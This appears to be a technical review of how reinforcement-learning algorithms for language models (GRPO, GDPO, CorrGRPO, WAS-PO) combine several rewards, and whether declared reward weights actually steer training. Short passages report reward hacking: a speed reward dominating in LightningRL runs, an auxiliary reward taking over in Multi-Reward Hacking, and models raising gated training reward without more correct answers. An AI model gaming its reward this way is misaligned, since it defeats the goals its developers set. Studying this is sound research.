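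*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the software adds a small constant to each standard deviation to stabilise components that barely vary. In Olaleye and colleagues' runs the constant is 0.0001, which has almost no effect on a standard deviation of 0.026. A component that doesn't vary at all within the group contributes nothing.

All-or-nothing components are less affected. In a group of four responses, their standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four responses get the same score. It can vary more in larger groups. In a group of 16, the standard deviation is 0.52 when half the responses fail the format check and 0.25 when only one fails, so GDPO's raw-reward weight on format roughly doubles as the model approaches perfect formatting.

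### GRPO changes the weights between prompts

GRPO keeps the declared ratios within a prompt, but it divides each prompt's whole reward by its standard deviation, σ_R(x). Suppose the declared weights are 1 for correctness and 0.3 for length, and the total reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. A point of correctness on the first prompt then has a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, and a point of length on the second has a weight of 0.3/0.05, or 6. If an update improves length on the second prompt at the expense of correctness on the first, GRPO weights length against correctness at 3 to 1 instead of the declared 0.3 to 1.

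In the extreme case, only one component varies within a group. If all four responses above were correct, GRPO would divide 0.3 times each length difference by 0.3 times the standard deviation of length. The weight cancels, so the advantages would be the same with a declared weight of 0.3 or 0.003. GDPO would keep the factor of 0.3. Under GRPO, the weight also cancels when every response is wrong. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that fill in several words at once, with rewards for accuracy and speed. They report that when every response in a group was wrong, the speed reward dominated, which often led to reward hacking.

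For a single all-or-nothing reward with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Without division by the standard deviation, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p). *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that GRPO, which does divide, makes it proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A prompt that the model answers correctly 2% of the time therefore produces an average update 28% as large as that from a prompt it answers correctly half the time, compared with 8% without the division.

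*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) points out that when responses to a prompt get nearly the same reward, dividing by a small number also magnifies the noise in the update, and that the minimum error is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

GDPO's final normalisation across the batch has a similar effect on step size. For a single reward, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that if the responses differ in score on only M of the batch's B prompts, this normalisation multiplies the advantages by √(B/M). When three-quarters of the prompts are so easy or so hard that all responses to each get the same score, the advantages on the remaining quarter double.

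### Is the change a distortion or a repair?

If the declared weights are exchange rates between raw scores, GDPO and batch-level normalisation distort them. In the worked example, the developer wanted a correct answer to be worth 3.3 points of length, but under GDPO it is worth only 0.15. GRPO preserves the declared rate within each prompt.

A developer who wants weights to set shares of influence would consider the same change a repair. Under GRPO, the largest difference in length between the four responses moves the total by only 0.018, so length barely affects which responses training favours. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, adopts GDPO because components with a high variance can otherwise dominate the total whatever their weights. GDPO standardises each component, which is also the dean's first solution to this problem, and it likewise leaves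 the effects of correlation in place.

GDPO also makes the units of each score irrelevant. If a developer marks correctness out of 100 instead of 1, correctness has 100 times the influence under GRPO, but GDPO's advantages stay the same. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which introduced an earlier algorithm that reweights rewards by their variances, presents this as a benefit because nobody has to tune the scales by hand.

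The drawback is that the exchange rate now changes with every prompt and throughout training. A developer can avoid this by measuring the standard deviations once. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, for a model that summarises several documents at a time. They weighted each reward by the inverse of its standard deviation, measured on about 5% of the training set. They then doubled the weight on covering the right topics relative to length, rescaled the weights to sum to 1, and trained with ordinary GRPO. If the standard deviations were 0.05 for topics and 0.20 for length, the weights would be in the ratio 40 to 5, or 0.89 and 0.11. The exchange rate is then explicit and fixed within each prompt, although the measured standard deviations may go out of date as the model changes.

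*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still "a form of implicit reward weighting". GDPO combines the components into one advantage before updating the model, so conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other.

### Different responses with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for using GDPO: GRPO discards distinctions between responses. Suppose two all-or-nothing rewards have equal weights and each prompt gets only two responses. In one group the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, because the better response earns both rewards. Liu and colleagues argue that satisfying two rewards should produce a stronger signal than satisfying one.

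With two responses, GRPO gives these advantages whenever the totals differ, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the difference. The weights then affect only which response gets the positive advantage. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates the two groups, giving advantages of ±0.5 in one and ±1 in the other. Liu and colleagues reply that in larger groups this change adds few distinct advantage values, whereas GDPO adds many.

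More distinct values are not always better, though. Suppose four responses score (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) on the two rewards.

| Response | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

GDPO prefers the second response because fewer responses in the group earned the second reward. But a developer who declared equal weights as an exchange rate said that the two rewards are worth the same, so the tie under GRPO is what they asked for. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, within a group, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two responses with the same weighted total. The paper presents this as a flaw, but if the weights are a fixed exchange rate, responses with equal totals should tie.

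One of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work. They consider three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but by their own formula each response's two normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, so GDPO gives no signal either.

### How GDPO performs

Liu and colleagues compared the rules on tool calling, in which a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. They trained small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

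| Model and training rule | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scores higher than GRPO on both measures at both model sizes. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain comes from finer distinctions and how much from a change of weights. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so it has far more influence under GRPO, and GDPO removes this difference in scale. We would expect that change alone to raise the format score, but the gain in accuracy is harder to explain this way.

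The run that did not divide by the standard deviation had the same weight ratio as GRPO within every prompt, yet the model never learned the format. A possible explanation is that under GRPO the model learns format mainly from prompts on which all four responses are equally correct. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the format differences on those prompts. Without the division, they remain small compared with the differences in correctness on other prompts.

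Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with separate rewards for passing tests, length and avoiding bugs. The model passed about 62% of tests, the main goal, under either rule, averaged over four benchmarks. GDPO did better on the secondary goals, lowering the share of overlong responses from 15.5% to 12.1% and the share of programs with bugs from 14.2% to 12.8%.

The largest reported difference comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write image captions. They gave equal weight to three continuous rewards: precision, coverage and language quality. On a measure of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with GDPO, and 38.0 after GRPO. GRPO also shortened the captions from 131 to 96 on their length measure, while GDPO lengthened them to 203.

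Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the leaderboard's data and measured accuracy on new prompts with their own score. With two rewards, GRPO scored 0.479 and GDPO 0.474, and with four they were again nearly tied. With three, GDPO led 0.446 to 0.397, but GRPO's results varied widely between runs. They also tried batch-level normalisation with two rewards, which reached an average training reward of 0.965 out of a possible 1.5, compared with 0.986 for GDPO.

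*What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts to train an agent with versions of GDPO. The plain version, with five components, failed because normalising each component diluted the signal from correctness. Two later versions learned nothing, and one was unstable. The book concludes that developers should make secondary rewards conditional on correctness instead of normalising them alongside it. These reports are weak evidence against GDPO in general, because they are summaries of run logs and one of the runs also ran out of memory. But the diagnosis fits the formula, because GDPO removes any priority that correctness had from having the largest spread.

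### Correlation in GRPO's divisor

In GRPO, correlation affects the divisor σ_R(x), which includes the covariances. All the components share this divisor, so correlation changes the size of a prompt's update but not the relative weights within it. For two components with weights and variances of 1, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ), which is 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.45 at −0.9. A response one point above the group's average total therefore gets an advantage more than four times as large at −0.9 as at 0.9. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* warns that a strong negative covariance can push the divisor towards zero and magnify noise.

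Hu and colleagues think the adjustment for correlation is useful but object that large-scale components control it. In their example, two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and a third, on a much larger scale, has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of them. The third reward's variance supplies 91% of the sum of variances and covariances, so the divisor hardly responds to the other two. Their algorithm, CorrGRPO, replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

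$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m_R(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_k \rho_{jk}}}.$$

In the example this reduces the divisor from 3.94 to 2.32. The numerator is unchanged, so the third reward still dominates the choice between responses. Hu and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the KL penalty, CorrGRPO's update for a prompt is GRPO's update multiplied by a positive number. Unlike GDPO, CorrGRPO doesn't change the declared exchange rate within a prompt.

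They tested it on the seven-part code reward described earlier. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four coding benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

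CorrGRPO scores highest at every model size, and GDPO clearly beats GRPO only at the largest. On the 228 test problems from the dataset used for training, the largest model solved 55 with CorrGRPO and 36 with GRPO. The smallest solved 9 and 7 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on tool calling, by about 2 to 3 points overall. It did better on most tests of agents that must finish a task while ignoring malicious instructions, though the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on one.

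It is less clear that correlation explains the gains. With a single reward, the correlations sum to 1, so CorrGRPO divides by 1 and is the same as GRPO without division by the standard deviation. With several rewards, CorrGRPO still doesn't scale the advantages to the spread of the total reward. Suppose seven of eight programs run, four pass, and nothing else varies. With the declared weights of 0.25 and 0.60, GRPO divides by 0.36 and CorrGRPO by 1.66, so CorrGRPO's advantages are about a fifth as large. The KL penalty isn't reduced, so it has more relative influence on the updates. Hu and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the model's responses staying varied for longer, but smaller updates alone might have that effect. They compared CorrGRPO with GRPO and GDPO, but a comparison with GRPO without division by the standard deviation would show whether the correlations matter.

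Adding the new divisor to other algorithms also gave mixed results. It raised the four-benchmark average from 50.30 to 51.56 when added to CISPO, which limits large updates differently from GRPO, and from 50.68 to 50.92 when added to DAPO, another variant of GRPO. It lowered the average from 48.88 to 48.21 when added to GDPO's final batch step.

None of these rules prevents double counting. If a developer adds an exact copy of correctness to a reward of correctness and length, correctness counts twice as much relative to length under GRPO, GDPO, batch-level normalisation and CorrGRPO. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore adds a whitening step after normalising each component.

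## When the weights are changed, does the trained model follow?

A developer can test a weight by changing it, training again and measuring the new model. Few published studies do this, because each setting needs its own training run. Liu and colleagues did, and found that changing a weight barely affected the trained model until they redefined the reward that the weight multiplied.

### A length weight with little effect

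Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another reward of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained separate models with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, using both GRPO and GDPO. They then sampled 16 responses to each problem in five test sets.

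The table gives results for the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition with 30 problems. "Over-long" is the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were over-long.

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over-long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over-long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
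| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the length weight raised the share of over-long responses by 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. Cutting the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 lowered the share under both rules, when it should have raised it. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, and even then at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit, compared with 14% before training.

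Each model wrote 480 responses, so the GDPO column amounts to only about 1, 7, 4 and 19 over-long ones. Accuracy tended to rise as the length weight fell, as a developer would hope. But sampling alone gives each accuracy figure a standard error of up to 2.3 points, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this sweep.

They argue that this happens because, when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model tends to maximise the easier one whatever the weights. Any response can earn the length reward by stopping early, while a correct answer to a competition problem is hard to produce. When they trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters and equal reward weights, the length reward was nearly at its maximum after about 100 steps, and correctness dropped early on before recovering.

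### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues then gated the length reward, so that only correct responses that were short enough earned it. They repeated the sweep with everything else unchanged.

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over-long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over-long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
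| 0.50 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

The over-long share now rises each time the weight falls, under both rules. Under GRPO the steps are fairly even, at 9.1, 5.5 and 7.4 points. Under GDPO nearly all of the rise comes as the weight drops from 1 to 0.75, and the other two steps together add less than a point. Liu and colleagues describe both sets of models as more predictable, which fits GRPO better than GDPO. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the GDPO model with a weight of 1 was unusual.

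Adding the gate also had a larger effect than any weight change made without it. With both weights at 1, the gate raised the over-long share from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO.

The weight had more effect in the gated model, where the two rewards were more strongly correlated. If correlation were what stops weights from working, gating should have reduced the weight's effect, because it ties the rewards together. The published AIME figures put bounds on the correlations. For the ungated GRPO model with a weight of 1, only 2.1% of responses missed the length reward, so that reward's correlation with correctness must lie between −0.15 and 0.15. For the gated model with the same weight, at least 24.1% of responses were both correct and short (53.3% minus 29.2%), and the formula for gated rewards then gives a correlation of at least 0.53. These figures pool all the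 AIME problems and describe the end of training, so the correlations within a prompt may differ.

### When is a long answer worth it?

A simple calculation suggests why the gate helped. Suppose the model can answer a problem either briefly or at length, with probabilities p_s and p_l of being right, and the length weight is w. Without the gate, a brief answer earns p_s + w on average and a long one earns p_l. The long answer is better only if

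$$w < p_l - p_s.$$

With the gate, a brief answer earns p_s(1 + w), so the long answer is better if

$$w < \frac{p_l - p_s}{p_s}.$$

| Chance of being right, brief | Chance of being right, long | Long is better below this weight, ungated | Long is better below this weight, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

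Without the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 doesn't change the better choice for any of these problems. With the gate, it changes the choice for the middle two, while a long answer remains the better choice for the hardest problem throughout. The two sweeps show roughly this pattern.

So the flat response in the first sweep doesn't show that training ignored the declared weights. A length weight of 0.25 makes a short answer worth a quarter as much as a correct one, and extra length may rarely raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points. When training at a weight of 1 under GRPO removed nearly all the long answers, AIME accuracy fell by only about 5 points. If the benefit of length is typically that small, changing the weight would affect the trade-off on a typical problem only near 0.05, and the lowest weight Liu and colleagues tested was 0.25.

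*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also finds that the weights needed for training to settle on the better response depend on a property of the prompt. In its small mathematical model of GRPO, the minimum ratio of main to auxiliary reward weight ranges from about 1.1 to 3.9. In the paper's experiments, changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward took over, but not where training ended up.

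The gated runs also depart from the theory of the optimised policy. Within a prompt, correctness can't have a negative covariance with a reward that requires it, so raising the length weight should never lower the accuracy of the best policy under a KL penalty. Under GRPO, average accuracy over the five test sets fell from 70.6% to 70.4%, 70.0% and 68.3% as the weight rose from 0.25 to 1. The theory assumes that a policy can make any correct response more probable directly. A real model often can't identify the correct response and can mainly adjust how long it works on the problem. The token limit, which was 8,000 in training and 32,000 in testing, may also explain part of the drop.

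### Difficulty, saturation, scale and correlation

A difference in scale between the two rewards is unlikely to explain the flat response. Both rewards are 0 or 1, and GDPO, which gives them equal spread within each group, produced much the same result as GRPO.

Scale does seem to matter elsewhere. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a driving policy with weights that changed during training. When the method summed the raw rewards, the policy kept maximising forward progress even though progress had a very low weight. It also never met the target for staying on the drivable area, even though that target had a weight close to the maximum. Normalising each reward before summing made both behaviours follow their weights. *ParetoSlider* (2026), on image generation, proves that summing rewards with unequal variances before normalising distorts the requested ratio. Both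 papers treat the weights as applying to standardised scores, not as exchange rates between raw ones.

A reward is *saturated* when it has stopped varying. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to judge other models' answers, points out that the weight on such a reward has no effect. If the 7-billion-parameter model learned brevity as quickly as the smaller one, its brevity reward was saturated for about four-fifths of the training.

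But a saturated reward may still need its weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shrinks the weights of nearly saturated rewards and finds that shrinking them more helps the neglected rewards but makes the saturated ones harder to preserve. The length reward could likewise be keeping responses short even though it appears inactive, because any response over the limit loses points.

Without the gate, GRPO cancels the length weight when all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, so a weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards brevity on that problem as hard as a weight of 1. With the gate, those answers give no signal about length. This difference may explain some of the improvement under GRPO, but not the flat response under GDPO, which keeps the weight.

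Difficulty and saturation are hard to separate in this experiment because the easy reward is also the one that saturates. The gate makes the length reward at least as hard to earn as a correct answer, which delays the point at which every response earns it. It also raises the correlation and removes the reward for short wrong answers. The two sweeps therefore show that a weight can work despite a strong correlation, but they can't show which of the gate's other effects made the difference.

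The correlation limits calculated above aren't independent evidence against correlation as a cause, either. A reward that nearly every response earns can't correlate strongly with one that half of them earn, so the low correlation in the ungated runs is partly due to saturation. The three properties were also hard to separate in the coding run by Hu and colleagues, where the easier reward levelled off early and its correlation with the harder one then rose.

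### Sweeps on other rewards

Rewards from learned models are less likely to saturate in this way because their scores usually vary continuously. Rame and colleagues used such rewards in their 2023 news-summary runs. A second sweep, on summaries of Reddit posts, also traced a front between the two single-reward models.

Rame and colleagues compared both sweeps with rewarded soup, a method that takes less compute. It trains one model per reward and then averages the two models' parameters in varying proportions. The fronts had similar shapes. Rame and colleagues also measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better. On the news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On the Reddit summaries, the scores were 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for separate training.

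A front shows which combinations of scores are possible, but not how far each change in the weights moves the model. Evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced outcomes, as Jiang and colleagues found on Reddit summaries.

*MATO* (2026) varied the balance between helpfulness and humour from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Three methods that involve training gave smooth, well-spread fronts, including one that trains directly on the weighted sum and one that combines separately trained policies. Methods that only described the desired balance in the prompt gave poorly spread fronts.

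The closest recent result on trading helpfulness against harmlessness is for a reward model, not a trained policy. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) steers a reward model by showing it examples that favour either answering a request or refusing it. As the share of examples favouring an answer rose from 0 to 1 in five settings, the model became more accurate on requests it should answer and less accurate on those it should refuse. A policy trained on such a reward might not respond as smoothly.

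The results are less even in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with few calls to outside tools. It uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model for mathematics and a 3-billion-parameter model for factual questions.

| Weight on accuracy : tool saving | Mathematics accuracy | Factual accuracy | Mathematics tool calls | Factual tool calls |
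|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 : 0.8 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 : 0.6 | 78.2% | 47.5% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 : 0.5 | 79.2% | 47.6% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 : 0.4 | 80.0% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 : 0.2 | 78.7% | 47.6% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Tool calls never fall as the accuracy weight rises. Accuracy rises by more than 6 points with the first increase in the weight, then changes little and dips slightly at the end. The paper presents this as robustness to the choice of weights, but it also means that over most of the range, developers can't improve accuracy much by raising its weight. The method ranks responses as well as summing their rewards, so the weights may matter less than they would in a plain sum.

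Few of these studies show how much the results vary between runs with the same weights. An exception from outside language models is *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, in which Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to decide whether LinkedIn sends a user a notification. The reward combined predicted visits to the site, predicted clicks and a penalty for each notification. The researchers tried four weights on visits, kept the other two weights fixed, and trained ten times at each setting. Policies trained with a higher weight on visits sent more notifications and gained more predicted visits, as intended. The results come from logged data, and the size of the effect isn't public because LinkedIn removed the values from the axes.

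These sweeps show that changing the weights often moves outcomes in the intended direction. None of them seems to report the correlations between its rewards, so we can't use them to check whether changing the weights works less well when the rewards are more correlated.

### How to test correlation by itself

No study seems to have varied the correlation between two rewards while holding their difficulty and scale fixed. Olaleye and colleagues come closest to studying correlation directly, but they acknowledge that gating produced much of the correlation. Their experiments with more rewards also used different types of reward, so number and type changed together.

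A cleaner experiment could start with two scores, u_1 and u_2, that are uncorrelated within each prompt, have equal variance, and rise at about the same speed when a model trains on either one alone. Both should have plenty of room to rise. The experimenter then defines the rewards as

$$r_1 = u_1, \qquad r_2 = \rho\, u_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; u_2.$$

The two rewards have equal variance, and the experimenter can set their correlation, ρ, to any value. If the scores are jointly normal, the rewards are also equally easy to raise.

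The next step is to fix the weight on r_1 at 1, lower the weight on r_2 from 1 to 0.25, and repeat this for several values of ρ. Under the formula for jointly normal scores with β fixed, the gain in r_2 should fall by 75% when ρ is 0 but by only 42% when ρ is 0.8, because the correlation lets the weight on r_1 raise r_2 as well. A second set of runs would keep ρ at 0 and replace u_2 with an easier score. If the gain still barely changed with the weight, difficulty or saturation would be enough to explain it. Starting the easier score well below its maximum and measuring the response before the score levels off would help to separate difficulty from saturation.

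For algorithms that sum the rewards before normalising, the experiment needs fewer runs than it seems to. With weights of 1 and w, the total reward is

$$(1 + \rho w)\, u_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; w\, u_2.$$

Training with w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8 is therefore identical to training on the uncorrelated scores with weights of 1.4 and 0.3. One grid of runs on u_1 and u_2 would cover every correlation. GDPO would need its own runs, because it normalises r_1 and r_2 separately. In both cases the experimenter would have to keep measuring the correlation within each prompt, since u_1 and u_2 may become correlated as the model changes.

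## Does removing the correlation restore the intended weights?

Whitening the rewards before adding them makes the declared weights apply to uncorrelated versions of the rewards. It also changes the weights on the original rewards and can make some of them negative, so that training discourages something the developer meant to encourage. Olaleye and colleagues tested this idea in the most detail, using their algorithm Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (WAS-PO).

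### What whitening does to the weights

WAS-PO standardises each reward over the whole batch and estimates the correlation matrix Σ. Write A for the vector of standardised rewards and Σ^{1/2} for the symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. The vector z = Σ^{-1/2}A then has uncorrelated entries with variance 1, because its covariance matrix is Σ^{-1/2}ΣΣ^{-1/2}, the identity. If we substitute A = Σ^{1/2}z into the ordinary weighted sum, we get

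$$w^\top A = (\Sigma^{1/2} w)^\top z.$$

An ordinary sum with weights w applies the weights Σ^{1/2}w to the uncorrelated components z. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.5. The ordinary sum then gives the uncorrelated components weights of 1.04 and 0.55, so the second counts for about half as much as the first instead of three-tenths. WAS-PO uses wᵀz instead, so the weights on these components are exactly 1 and 0.3.

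Infinitely many other transformations would also remove the correlation, because rotating uncorrelated variables with equal variance leaves them uncorrelated, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer point out in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (2015). Olaleye and colleagues need a version in which each component still corresponds to one reward, so that the declared weights apply to the rewards they were set for. Whitening by principal components produces mixtures that match no particular reward, and Cholesky whitening gives results that depend on the order in which the developer lists the rewards. The symmetric form, Σ^{-1/2}, called ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening, maximises the total correlation between the components and their corresponding rewards.

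Each component matches its original reward less closely as the rewards become more correlated. When the correlation between the format and correctness rewards is 0.5, the format component has a correlation of 0.97 with the format reward. When the two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, the format component has a correlation of 0.77 with the format reward and 0.63 with the correctness reward, so it is hard to say what a weight on that component means.

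To find the weights on the original rewards, write wᵀz as (Σ^{-1/2}w)ᵀA and recall that each entry of A is a raw reward minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. With D as the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, the raw-reward weights are

$$\omega = D^{-1}\Sigma^{-1/2} w,$$

up to a common factor, and under the same approximations as for GDPO. In the example, the weights on the standardised rewards are 1.03 for correctness and 0.04 for format. Whitening has almost stopped rewarding format directly, because the correctness reward already favours well-formatted answers.

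### When whitening reverses a reward

With a slightly higher correlation, the weight on format would be negative. To see when this happens, take two rewards with weights a and b, where a is at least as large as b, and split the weights into a shared part, (a + b)/2, and an opposing part, (a − b)/2. The shared part multiplies the sum of the two standardised rewards, which has a variance of 2(1 + ρ). The opposing part multiplies their difference, which has a variance of only 2(1 − ρ). Whitening divides the shared part by √(1 + ρ) and the opposing part by √(1 − ρ), which gives

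$$s = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}} \quad \text{and} \quad d = \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}.$$

The new weights are s + d on the heavier reward and s − d on the lighter one. The lighter reward's weight is negative when d is greater than s. This happens when (a − b)²(1 + ρ) is greater than (a + b)²(1 − ρ), which simplifies to

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The smaller a reward's weight, the less correlation it takes to reverse it. The threshold is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, 0.55 (0.6/1.09) for weights of 1 and 0.3, and 0.20 for weights of 1 and 0.1. With equal weights, neither reward is reversed.

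When the correlation is close to 1, removing it makes the algorithm mostly reward the difference between two nearly identical scores. At a correlation of 0.98, for example, the weights of 1 and 0.3 become 2.94 and −2.01.

### Whitening or full inversion?

An alternative is to use the weights Σ⁻¹w, as Beauducel and Kock do for composite indicators. Each reward's covariance with the total then equals its declared weight. The table compares the options for declared weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.7. It shows the optimised policy's gains in standard deviations, assuming jointly normal scores and β = 1.

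| Method | Weights on the standardised rewards | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum, w | 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.21 and 1.00 |
| Whitened sum, Σ^{-1/2}w | 1.14 and −0.14 | 1.04 and 0.66 |
| Full inversion, Σ⁻¹w | 1.55 and −0.78 | 1.00 and 0.30 |

The ordinary sum keeps the declared exchange rate between standardised rewards. Full inversion makes the gains match the declared ratio, but it turns the lighter reward's weight negative once the correlation exceeds b/a (0.3 here), a lower threshold than under whitening. The whitened sum keeps neither the declared exchange rate nor the declared ratio of gains on the original scores. Its gains match that ratio only on the uncorrelated components, which are not the scores the developer set out to improve.

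Whitening therefore suits a developer who cares about those components, but it is hard to think of a practical reason to care about them. Olaleye and colleagues accept that weights on raw rewards need no correction. A developer who intends the weights to apply to the raw rewards can use GRPO, or CorrGRPO from Hu and colleagues.

### Higher training reward, but not higher accuracy

Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer requests with a function call in JSON, a standard data format. The accuracy reward, which had a weight of 1, was 0 if the response contained no valid JSON object and 0.1 if the call named the wrong function. Otherwise, it depended on how many arguments were right. They then added rewards for format (weight 0.5), length (0.3) and structure (0.2), each of which required an accuracy reward above zero.

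The training reward in the table is the sum of the rewards, weighted as declared and averaged over 500 steps. Held-out accuracy is the final model's accuracy score on 500 new prompts. With four rewards, it covers only two of the three runs.

| Number of rewards | Runs | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
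| 2 | 7 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO earned less training reward than GDPO in every run with two rewards and more in every run with three or four. Its average held-out accuracy was never higher than GDPO's. The gaps with two and three rewards could be due to chance (p = 0.09 and 0.22), and the gap of 0.03 with four is based on two runs.

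The higher training reward doesn't show that whitening applied the intended weights, because training reward is a weighted sum of raw scores and WAS-PO optimises a different quantity. The estimated correlation between accuracy and format averaged about 0.65, and correlations among the other rewards averaged about 0.80. At these averages, WAS-PO's weights on the standardised rewards are 1.05, 0.30 and −0.15 with three rewards, and 1.10, 0.39, −0.06 and −0.26 with four. In the four-reward runs, length and structure had negative weights, but the model trained with WAS-PO still scored higher on both than the model trained with GDPO.

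The gate explains how this could happen. With four rewards, 87% of WAS-PO's training responses had an accuracy score above zero, compared with 83% for GDPO, and every such response could receive the other rewards. Even a call to the wrong function passes the gate, and with good format and structure it scores about 1.0 out of a possible 1.9. A model can therefore raise its training reward considerably without making more correct calls.

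### Whitening or batch normalisation?

Unlike GDPO, WAS-PO whitens the rewards and normalises them over the batch instead of within each prompt. To separate the two changes, Olaleye and colleagues ran a version with batch-level normalisation and no whitening. On the same three random seeds with two rewards, the average training reward was 0.986 for GDPO, 0.965 for batch normalisation alone and 0.972 for WAS-PO. Batch normalisation thus seems to account for the drop in reward. Whitening may have recovered a little of it, but the 0.007 gain is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same configuration.

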